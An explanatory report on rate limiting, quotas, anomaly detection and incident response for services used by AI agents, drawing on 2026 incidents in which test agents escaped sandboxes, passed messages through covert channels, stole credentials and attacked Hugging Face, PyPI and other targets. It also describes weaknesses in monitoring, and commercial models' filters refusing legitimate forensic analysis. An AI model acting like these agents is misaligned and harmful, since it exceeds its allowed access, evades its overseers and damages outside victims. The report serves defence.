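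Separate limits for resource-intensive actions are useful because requests differ so much in the work they cause. One request might fetch a single bug report, and another might fetch every report with all its comments. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) describes a cap on the computing resources that a single query can use, however few queries the caller sends.

Spending limits address the same problem by capping costs. According to Flores in *GitHub Weekly*, GitHub said "a handful of requests" to Copilot, its coding assistant, could cost more than a customer's plan. Zavodchik and colleagues argue that spending limits are a security control as well as a business one. This makes sense for a tool server that pays another company for each call, because a hijacked agent could otherwise run up a large bill overnight.

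### Why limits made for people suit agents badly

An agent summarizing this week's bug reports may request all 40 at once, finish in seconds and send nothing more until the next day, whereas a person would open them one at a time. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, limits designed for people are almost certainly too loose for agents overall and "too restrictive in the wrong dimensions".

The token bucket shows how both can be true. The table compares a limit suited to a person with one suited to this agent.

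| | Limit for a person | Limit for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bucket | 5 | 50 |
| Refill | One unit every 5 seconds | One unit a minute |
| Time to admit 40 requests | 175 seconds | None |
| Most requests in 24 hours | 17,285 | 1,490 |

The first limit makes the agent wait nearly three minutes for a small job, yet allows over 17,000 requests a day, far more than any person would make by hand. The second lets the agent start at once and cuts the daily maximum by more than 90%. It inconveniences the manager only if they want a second large job straight away. A service that expects agents should therefore consider a larger bucket with a slower refill, even though a larger bucket allows larger bursts.

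Agents and their harnesses also retry failed requests, which adds to the load if the service is already overloaded. GitHub (2026) describes a failure on 17 August that began with a new peak in traffic. A fault in client software then caused so many retries that they slowed the recovery of one login service. GitHub does not say that the clients were agents, but an agent that keeps retrying until it succeeds could cause the same problem.

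Agents can also run in parallel. If ten agents share one account with a limit of 5,000 requests an hour, each can make only 500 on average, and one faulty agent can use up the allowance of the other nine. Giving each agent its own limit solves this, but then the customer's total allowance grows with every agent it starts.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional but requires that servers "MUST" limit the rate of tool calls. It does not specify a number, a method, or whether to count calls by token, account or address, so a server that allowed a million calls a second would arguably comply.

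Many developers seem to do little about rate limiting. According to *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026), most public MCP servers have no limit, the wrong limit or one so tight that it breaks the protocol. The article is on the website of Zuplo, which sells rate limiting and so has a commercial interest in the claim. But Splunk's limiter also sets no limits until an administrator chooses some, and according to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, rate limits are off by default in the version of GitHub's software that customers run themselves.

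The July 2026 version of MCP makes some limits easier to enforce and others harder. A gateway in front of the server can now use request headers to count calls to each tool. The Agentic AI Foundation advises gateways to reject a request if its header and body don't match, because the gateway might otherwise count the call against the wrong tool.

Zavodchik and colleagues recommend a limit for each session, but MCP no longer has sessions. A service that runs several copies of its server also has to share the counts between them. Splunk's beta limiter counts separately on each machine, so a limit of 100 calls a minute could let through 400 across four machines.

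### How GitHub adjusted to agents

GitHub is the best-documented example of a large service coping with agents' traffic. In 2025, developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month and pushed nearly 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) over the year, according to GitHub's *Octoverse*. Claw Times (2026) quotes its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that commits on GitHub had reached 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year.

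Claw Times attributes the growth to coding agents. The commit figures do not separate agents from people, but the site also repeats an estimate that agents opened about 17 million pull requests in March 2026, up from about 4 million the previous September. Claw Times got that estimate through two other publications, so it deserves some caution. GitHub's planning is consistent with rapid growth. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began increasing its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 had decided that it needed to prepare for 30 times its current scale.

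GitHub also changed its limits several times:

- In May 2025 it introduced new limits for callers who had not logged in, because of an increase in scraping (automated copying of data). GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) covers copying repositories and downloading single files as well as API calls.
- In July 2025 it began counting requests that time out against the caller's hourly limit, according to GitHub's *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025).
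- In September 2025 it introduced the cap on the resources that one query can use.
- In January 2026 it limited each repository to 200 new cache entries a minute. Downloads from the cache were unaffected.
- From June 2026, using Copilot consumed GitHub AI Credits, which ties heavy use to spending.

GitHub cited agents as the reason only for some of its restrictions on Copilot, where it also tightened usage limits and paused new sign-ups for several plans. The other changes protect the service from any client that uses it heavily. Most of them limit the work that requests cause, or restrict one resource-intensive action, without changing the basic hourly request limit. That seems a sensible response to agents, whose requests vary more in the work they cause than a person's clicks do.

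### Preventing an overload

Rate limits would have been most useful at Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, which stopped working on 4 July 2026 after what OpenAI calls "sustained high-volume agent activity". A cap on total traffic would probably have kept the store running, though a cap for each caller would have been fairer. Many test runs shared one credential, and limiting that credential would have slowed the harmless agents along with the rest, so OpenAI would have needed to count requests by sandbox.

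A limit would not have prevented the break-in that came before the outage, because obtaining an administrator's token took very few requests. It might even have delayed OpenAI's discovery of the unauthorized accounts, since the outage led to that discovery. A service that limits traffic should therefore alert its staff when a caller keeps reaching the limit, because the limit may otherwise hide the symptom of a serious problem.

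Limits on one kind of action could also have restricted the second message board, which the agents built from folder names. The board averaged roughly 1,000 entries per agent, and an agent that only installs packages might need far fewer. A quota on new entries for each sandbox would have made it hard to share files, since each file took hundreds or thousands of entries. It would have been much less effective against short messages, which can still contain passwords.

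### The volume of the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted at a much lower rate than the outage might suggest. The company recovered roughly 17,600 actions, which took place over 107.8 hours by the start and end times in the summary that Schneier reproduces. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour across all the agents.

The average hides large differences between days. The table uses the daily counts reported by noze.

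| Date | Recovered actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

Even the hourly figures for single days don't show shorter bursts. They also count actions, such as running a command on the outside machine, rather than requests to Hugging Face, and one command might send no requests or hundreds. The agents' control program, for example, checked for new instructions every five seconds. That is 720 checks an hour on one worker, or about 29,500 if the program ran on all 41 compromised workers at once. Those checks came from Hugging Face's own machines, so a limit on outside callers might not cover them.

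These figures are not enough to calculate whether a particular limit would have stopped the attack, but they suggest that the traffic was small for a large public service. The average of 163 actions an hour is about 3% of the hourly requests that GitHub allows one ordinary user. Even at ten requests per action, the total would have been within that user's allowance.

The most important steps needed hardly any traffic. The first successful attack on a worker took one uploaded dataset and one request to open it, so a limit low enough to prevent it would have closed the site to everybody.

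The attacks in other companies' tests were similar in this respect. Claude Mythos 5 put malware on PyPI with only three versions of one package, and attempted the takeover of myNetwork with one pull request. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets, but each may have received only a few requests, leaving its owner little to count.

### One operator with many tokens

Separate rate limits for each token are weak protection against an operator who holds many tokens. If each token has its own bucket, which holds *b* units and refills at *r* units a second, *k* tokens together allow up to *k*(*b* + *rt*) requests in *t* seconds. The bug tracker's bucket holds 10 units and refills at 2 a second, so one token allows up to 70 requests in 30 seconds and 14 tokens allow up to 980.

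If the 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI counted all belonged to different users, per-account limits would have failed in the same way as per-token limits, because the traffic would have looked like modest use by 14 customers. A per-operator limit would have required a way to link the credentials, which was difficult because the agents used other people's accounts and machines.

In the Drift thefts of 2025, by contrast, all the stolen tokens belonged to one application, so Salesforce could have limited their total use. If it had let the application export 10,000 records a day from each of 700 customers, the thieves could still have taken 7 million records a day. A second quota on the application's total exports could have been far lower, because a chat agent rarely needs many records from every customer on the same day.

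When a service can't tell who is behind a set of tokens, it can apply the limit to the resource it wants to protect. GitHub, for example, caps cache entries per repository, regardless of who adds them. A service could similarly cap how many records leave one customer's database in a day. But a hostile caller could use up the allowance and lock out the customer, so this works better for rare actions like bulk exports than for ordinary reading.

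### Limits on sensitive actions and exported data

Some actions are so rare in normal use that a very low limit on them does little harm. Agents created 22 administrators on Artifactory, a package store. Few package stores need two new administrators in a day, so a limit of one a day would have disrupted little normal use. But the agents had become administrators themselves, so the limit would have had to run somewhere that Artifactory's administrators could not change it.

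Rate limits and quotas are better at stopping an agent from repeating an action many times than at preventing a single harmful act. In one of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories, which a daily cap could have reduced to a handful. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* covers limits on pull requests, which take up maintainers' time. These limits may spare maintainers many poor contributions, but a single malicious pull request can still do harm if a maintainer accepts it. For the most dangerous actions, such as creating an administrator, the best limit may be zero unless a second person approves.

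Quotas on exported data address theft more directly than limits on requests, because one request can return a whole file. Their value depends on how much data customers normally export. In the Drift case, a quota on exported records could have cut the losses considerably. A quota would have helped less at Hugging Face. The largest stolen file that OpenAI describes was 731 megabytes, and many users of a site for sharing AI models download far more than that for ordinary reasons.

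A quota also measures quantity, which is a poor guide to harm when the data contains credentials. A single key from one of the support cases in the Drift thefts could have given the thief access to another company's systems. Reducing an export from a million records to a thousand makes the thief less likely to find a useful key, but does not rule it out.

### The cost to legitimate users

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. A customer who is moving to another service needs to export everything at once, which looks much like data theft. A company with a deadline may need 50 agents for one afternoon. When an agent is hijacked or its token is stolen, the attacker's requests may use up the owner's allowance, leaving the owner unable to work.

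Badly explained limits cause further trouble. GitHub used to list code-scanning uploads as a separate limit, although they shared an allowance with other requests, so customers misread how much they had left. Its cap on resource-intensive queries can return partial results along with an error. A person would probably notice the missing data, but a careless agent might summarize the partial results as if they were complete. A clear refusal with a retry time is safer and reduces pointless retries.

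Even GitHub's engineers find it hard to choose the right rate limits. During a failure on 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database, and the engineers' first emergency limits were slightly too high to protect it. In another failure that month, internal rate limits slowed the recovery until the engineers raised them. A small service without such a team will probably do worse, and should expect to adjust its limits as it learns how customers' agents behave.

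Nearly any service can be overloaded, so general traffic limits are worthwhile, and a generous token bucket keeps them from hindering legitimate agents much. Strict quotas make most sense for exports and other rare actions, provided customers can get an exception quickly. Waiting an hour for approval to export a whole database harms a customer much less than having it stolen overnight.

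## Detecting an agent that is attacking

A quota can slow an overnight theft, but someone still has to notice the theft and stop it. Anomaly detection looks for activity that is unusual for a caller or a system. In principle, it can expose even an attacker that has a valid token and stays within every limit.

In the summer of 2026, monitoring tools gave more warnings than one would expect from the damage, but staff misjudged some of them or acted on them too late. Other victims had no warning and learned of the break-in from the company that had been testing the agent.

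### From a log entry to a cancelled token

The product manager's bug tracker could watch for an attack in five steps.

1. It records every call, with the token, the network address, the tool, the time and the amount of data it returned.
2. It builds a baseline for each caller from several weeks of records. The manager's agent reads 40 reports on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 10.
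3. It scores departures from the baseline. A simple score is *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is today's count, *μ* the average and *σ* the standard deviation. A day with 55 reports scores 1.5, which is unremarkable. A day with 440 reports scores 40.
4. It correlates the score with other signals. A busy day may be innocent, but it is more suspicious if the token has also appeared at a new address and used the export tool for the first time.
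5. It responds by suspending the token, asking the manager or waking an engineer.

### Why baselines built on people fail

Many detectors look for behaviour that a person could not manage, such as hundreds of requests a minute, work at all hours, or logins from two distant places within an hour. A harmless agent may do all of this, because it sends requests in bursts, works while its owner sleeps, and may run on rented machines whose addresses keep changing. If a service keeps its old detection rules, its staff will receive many alarms about good customers and will probably start ignoring the alarms.

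A separate baseline for each agent helps, but it doesn't stay accurate for long. The agent's work changes with every request from its owner, and its behavior can change when the developer replaces the model. An update to a popular coding agent could make thousands of customers look abnormal at once. New customers also have no history from which to build a baseline.

The service's own programs are much more predictable than its callers. Hugging Face's dataset workers open datasets and do little else, so a worker that starts running commands or collecting keys is suspicious, whoever caused it. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, recommends an alarm that goes off when a worker program starts a command line or a download tool. It also recommends alarms for when credentials are collected, when those credentials are later used in unusual ways, and when a new or AI-related program contacts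 an unfamiliar destination. Elastic advises customers to keep these alarms on even for approved agents, which is good advice because a trusted agent may have been hijacked.

The July attack would have produced many such signals. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud call as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A program that opens datasets doesn't need to simulate destructive actions. Most of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions also failed, and repeated failures stand out in a program that normally works. But some of those failures happened on outside machines, where Hugging Face could not see them at the time.

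### Ten hostile sessions in a million

Even an excellent detector can overwhelm its users with false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service handles a million sessions a day, and 10 of them are hostile. A session here means all activity under one token that day. The detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, or about 10.
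- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, more than a day's work for 30 people.

Now suppose the service adds a second signal of the same quality and raises an alarm only when a session triggers both. If the signals are independent, about 9 hostile sessions trigger both (10 × 0.95 × 0.95), and so does about 1 harmless session (999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001). About nine in ten alarms are then real, and one engineer can check them all in a morning.

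Real signals are rarely independent. A customer who is leaving for another service may export a lot of data from a new machine, which sets off both alarms for the same innocent reason. The next table shows how quickly this overlap reduces the benefit of the second signal, assuming it still confirms 9 of the hostile sessions.

| Chance that the second signal also flags a session the first wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
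|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 20% | 200 | 4% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

A service should combine signals that have different innocent causes. Data volume and a new address are a poor combination because an agent's legitimate move to a new server produces both. It is better to pair data volume with an attempt to use somebody else's key.

A service only has to notice an attack once, so when an attack spreads over many sessions, the service can use a stricter detector that misses most hostile sessions but raises few false alarms. Suppose the detector catches 30% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless ones. With 10 hostile sessions and a million harmless ones, it produces about 3 true alarms and 10 false ones. If the 10 hostile sessions belong to one attack and the detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing the whole attack is 0.7^10,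 or about 3%. Misses are seldom independent, since sessions in one attack tend to resemble one another, and the first alarm might come after the theft. But a service that can't check a thousand alarms a day is still better off with the stricter detector.

### Telling an agent from a person

Hugging Face's responders noticed behavior that suggested the attacker was a machine, and Elastic lists several examples. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart. They followed a skilled step with a malformed command. They also left encryption keys behind, and their searches included words from their test, which revealed their goal.

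Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alarms, not as grounds for blocking a caller. It gives no error rates. More importantly, the signs distinguish agents from people, but the service needs to distinguish attackers from customers. A customer's harmless agent can also lose track of its work and repeat itself. On a service where agents make a fifth of the queries, the fact that a suspicious caller is an agent is only weak evidence that it is an attacker.

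Research on monitoring tool calls has a similar gap. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes ADR, a system Uber built to monitor its own agents. A sensor records each agent's prompts, reasoning and tool calls, including its MCP traffic. A two-stage detector then looks for exposed credentials, prompt injection, data theft and tool use that breaks company policy. Uber tested ADR on more than 300 tasks covering 17 attack techniques, but the newsletter gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

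Even a perfect score on a test of that size would not resolve the base-rate problem. A detector that raised no false alarms in 300 harmless tasks could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1% (statisticians estimate this limit as 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a million harmless sessions would produce 10,000 false alarms. Vendors and researchers would need to test a detector on many thousands of ordinary sessions to show that it is usable on a busy service.

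ADR also depends on the agent's prompts and reasoning, which only the agent's operator has, so a bug tracker could not run ADR on the calls it receives.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, account or server that no legitimate user has any reason to access. It largely avoids the base-rate problem, because almost nobody triggers it by accident.

Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, helped write a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack. In an article for SANS, he explains that the agents' early scouting appeared as separate low-confidence probes, none of which met the threshold for escalation. He recommends planting many decoys, including fake package registries and whole fake clusters, because they slow an agent down and give defenders a signal they can trust. He also thinks agents cannot easily tell decoys from real systems.

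The July attack fits this argument. OpenAI's agents tried credentials they had found in a public dataset, an archive of pasted text and the files of compromised workers, and then passed them to hundreds of other agents. One fake key among the real ones in a worker's files might have exposed the attack on Saturday morning. A fake key in a customer's support case could also have exposed the Drift thefts as soon as the thieves tried it. OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research network.

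Nobody in these accounts measured how often decoys catch an agent, so Lee's confidence rests on judgment and one large incident. An agent misled by a prompt injection may also read only the records it has permission to read and never access a fake key, so decoys will mostly miss this kind of attack.

### What set off the alarms

The table shows how each organization first noticed the activity and what happened next. Times are in UTC.

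| Organization | First warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Scanning inside its research network, 27 June | Staff let the test continue |
| OpenAI, early July | Outage of its package store, with an alert on 5 July | Store offline that day, tests running again on 7 July |
| Hugging Face | Signals from several tools during the attack | Agents cut off on 13 July |
| OpenAI, late July | Unusual identity requests, 12:03 on 19 July | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
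| AISI | Data leaving through an anonymity network, 28 July | All runs stopped within an hour |
| PyPI | Automatic security systems | Package removed after roughly an hour |
| myNetwork | A student who read the proposed code | Maintainer refused it |
| Two companies attacked in Anthropic's tests | None | Anthropic informed them on 27 July |

### Hugging Face's quiet alarm

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security alerts from daily noise. In its first notice, the company credited this system with finding the attack by correlating several signals. But according to noze's summary of the longer account, several layers of monitoring produced signals that no person or system raised in priority, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the system did connect the signals but failed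 to alert the staff on call.

These versions differ on whether the correlation worked. Most likely, the software linked the signals but rated the result too low to wake anyone. If so, Hugging Face had already picked a real attack out of the noise, which is the hard part, and lost time on the comparatively easy step of alerting someone.

The delay gave the agents time to do more damage. Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. They took secrets from the first worker early on Saturday 11 July. If an engineer had cut them off by midnight that day, they could not have joined the company's private network on Sunday evening or copied its source code on Monday morning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes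 on any day of the week.

### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had a chance to act before any of its three alerts. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it, but the activity continued.

On 27 June the monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the scan to a cyber evaluation. They also recognized that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test could continue. Perhaps they were reassured because tracing an alarm to a known test is usually good news, but the scan was not acceptable just because its source was known.

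Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July and took the store offline that day. But the managers responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant. They repaired a server and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

The accounts record no alert at OpenAI that led anyone to intervene during the next 11 days, while its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI failed to detect the attack, and when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it still did not know that its own agents were responsible.

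Most of the serious damage to OpenAI itself happened while staff were investigating the alert of 19 July. At 12:03 the monitoring tool reported unusual requests about identities and permissions. The agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, which is not slow for a human investigation.

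All three alerts came at a weekend, as did the break-in at Hugging Face. This timing suggests that a service whose security team works only on weekdays is poorly protected against agents that run all the time. Weekend staffing can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI, though, because people investigated each alert.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but such a claim is easier to make after studying the attack. Anthropic's experience is also a reason for caution, since one of its monitors flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's excuses. A page would not have helped on 27 June, because staff already had the important facts.

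To deal with that problem more directly, OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. This changes what happens when people are unsure, which seems to have been the crucial weakness in June.

### Detection that came late, by luck or not at all

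The UK institute, by contrast, reacted quickly to an alert that came late. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting against outside people since 25 July. The institute says that the alert came from general network monitoring and that it had nothing built to watch an evaluation as it ran, which it is now adding.

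PyPI's automatic systems removed Mythos 5's malware without waiting for anyone to investigate. A package registry is well suited to automatic removal because it can inspect what a caller uploads instead of guessing the caller's intentions. If the systems remove a harmless package, its author can complain and PyPI can restore it.

In the open-source project myNetwork, detection depended on a student and a maintainer who read the code. A small project can hardly afford a security team, but it can adopt the student's method of running suspicious code in isolation before trusting it.

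The companies attacked in Anthropic's tests did worst at detection. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of those break-ins dated from April. The owner of the machine attacked in January learned of the attack about seven months later. These attacks used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, that defenders have known about for decades. The victims therefore needed basic monitoring far more than a detector designed for AI agents.

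Anthropic's own record shows that the tester had the transcripts containing the evidence for months before it looked for these cases. It began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day.

### Cutting off access

Revoking a stolen token may be enough to stop a single thief who has only that token. If the attackers are agents that share what they find, the service has to revoke every credential they could have reached, and do so at nearly the same time, or another agent will try one that still works. The service also has to replace any signing key the agents could have read.

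Hugging Face cut off the attackers' network access and then replaced credentials, starting with the ones it knew they had touched. Cleaning the machines was harder. Lee writes that the agents had left test code that responders could not distinguish from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. He advises doing the same in such cases instead of trying to reconstruct a path that the agent may partly have hallucinated. Rebuilding takes more machine time but avoids an investigation whose result nobody could fully trust.

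A developer can switch off the model, which a service cannot do. OpenAI shut down the work of the whole model family by 23 July and stopped training the research model on 25 July. It then found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Because the model's owner can take that long to find every copy, a service has to plan for attacks that continue after the first shutdown.

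### Finding the operator and telling the victims

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was running the agents, so it could not contact the only company that could stop them at the source. The two companies connected their investigations only when they compared stolen credentials four days later.

That match was partly luck, because OpenAI happened to have kept the agents' files and its staff happened to get in touch. Companies could make such matches more often by comparing fingerprints of stolen credentials, which let two parties check whether they hold the same secret without revealing it. A tester can also help by publishing a contact that someone answers at night and by recording every outside address its agents use.

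Hugging Face also had the agents' own logs from the outside machine, which most victims never get, and matched them against its platform's records, as Schneier's excerpt describes. The company's own network traffic records were still important because, according to noze, they let it rule out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. A service without such records may have to tell its customers to assume that their data was copied.

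Notification is slow and incomplete even when the responsible party tries to reach the victims. Anthropic identified its three victims on a Friday and notified two of them the following Monday, but was still trying to contact the third when it published its account later that week. AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before announcing it, and they worked together to warn the users the agents had approached.

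Elastic, a Drift customer, received no notice that it was affected by the Drift thefts. It investigated anyway after the public announcement and found that the thieves may have had access to one of its email accounts through Drift. Its Salesforce records were untouched. A customer of a breached supplier should check its own logs, because the supplier's list of victims may be wrong.

### Models that refused to read the evidence

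Hugging Face used language models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It says the model let it do in hours what would normally take days. The help mattered because the agents had encoded much of what they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that analysts found the rest after working out the encoding. Until then, Hugging Face could not have known which keys to replace.

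A filter that accepts anyone's claim to be doing legitimate security work would protect very little, because the spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 made the same claim. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Developers could approve known security teams in advance, though this would help only the teams that had already applied.

Lee argues that an exception process is no substitute for a model the team has already tested, and SC Media similarly argues that defenders should have a model that will process real evidence. They are right that the middle of an attack, especially on a weekend, is a bad time to ask for permission. A company too small to run such a model could at least make sure that the firm it would call in an emergency has one.

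### Ordinary security or something new

People who studied these incidents disagree about whether agents need their own kind of detection. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the episode "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He mainly criticizes OpenAI's sandbox, which gave every agent access to a shared service with a route to the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the lessons as familiar, and identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as what is new. AISI also recommends standard good practice. Elastic says its existing rules cover several stages of the attack on Hugging Face, but it sells those rules. Its demonstration replayed the attack with mock data, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

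Lee et al. want detection tuned for many simultaneous bursts of activity, and want companies to decide in advance who may shut an agent down. OpenAI argues that defenders can no longer assume that an attacker has a human's limited attention.

The recorded incidents support the first group's view of how to notice an attack. A network scan, an outage, odd identity requests and traffic through Tor would have been suspicious even if a person had caused them. The only unusual tool was Hugging Face's language model, which sorted alarms that ordinary monitoring had already raised. A service without ordinary monitoring would gain little from a product marketed as able to recognize agents.

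The second group is more convincing about what should happen after an alarm. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets while people were investigating, and Hugging Face's intruders went from one worker to two clusters in under 13 hours. Waiting for an engineer to understand the whole attack before suspending anything is too slow. Automatic suspension will sometimes cut off an innocent customer, so the base-rate arithmetic matters. A service can reasonably suspend first and apologize later if nine in ten alarms are real, but not if only one in a hundred is, because nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent.

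Detecting hijacked agents does require a new approach, because their requests may be normal in every way a service can measure. The useful evidence is in the prompts and tool results that systems like Uber's record, and those belong to the agent's owner. A service can still help by sending each customer a short, readable account of what their agent did. From that account, the product manager would see immediately that nobody had asked for the export.
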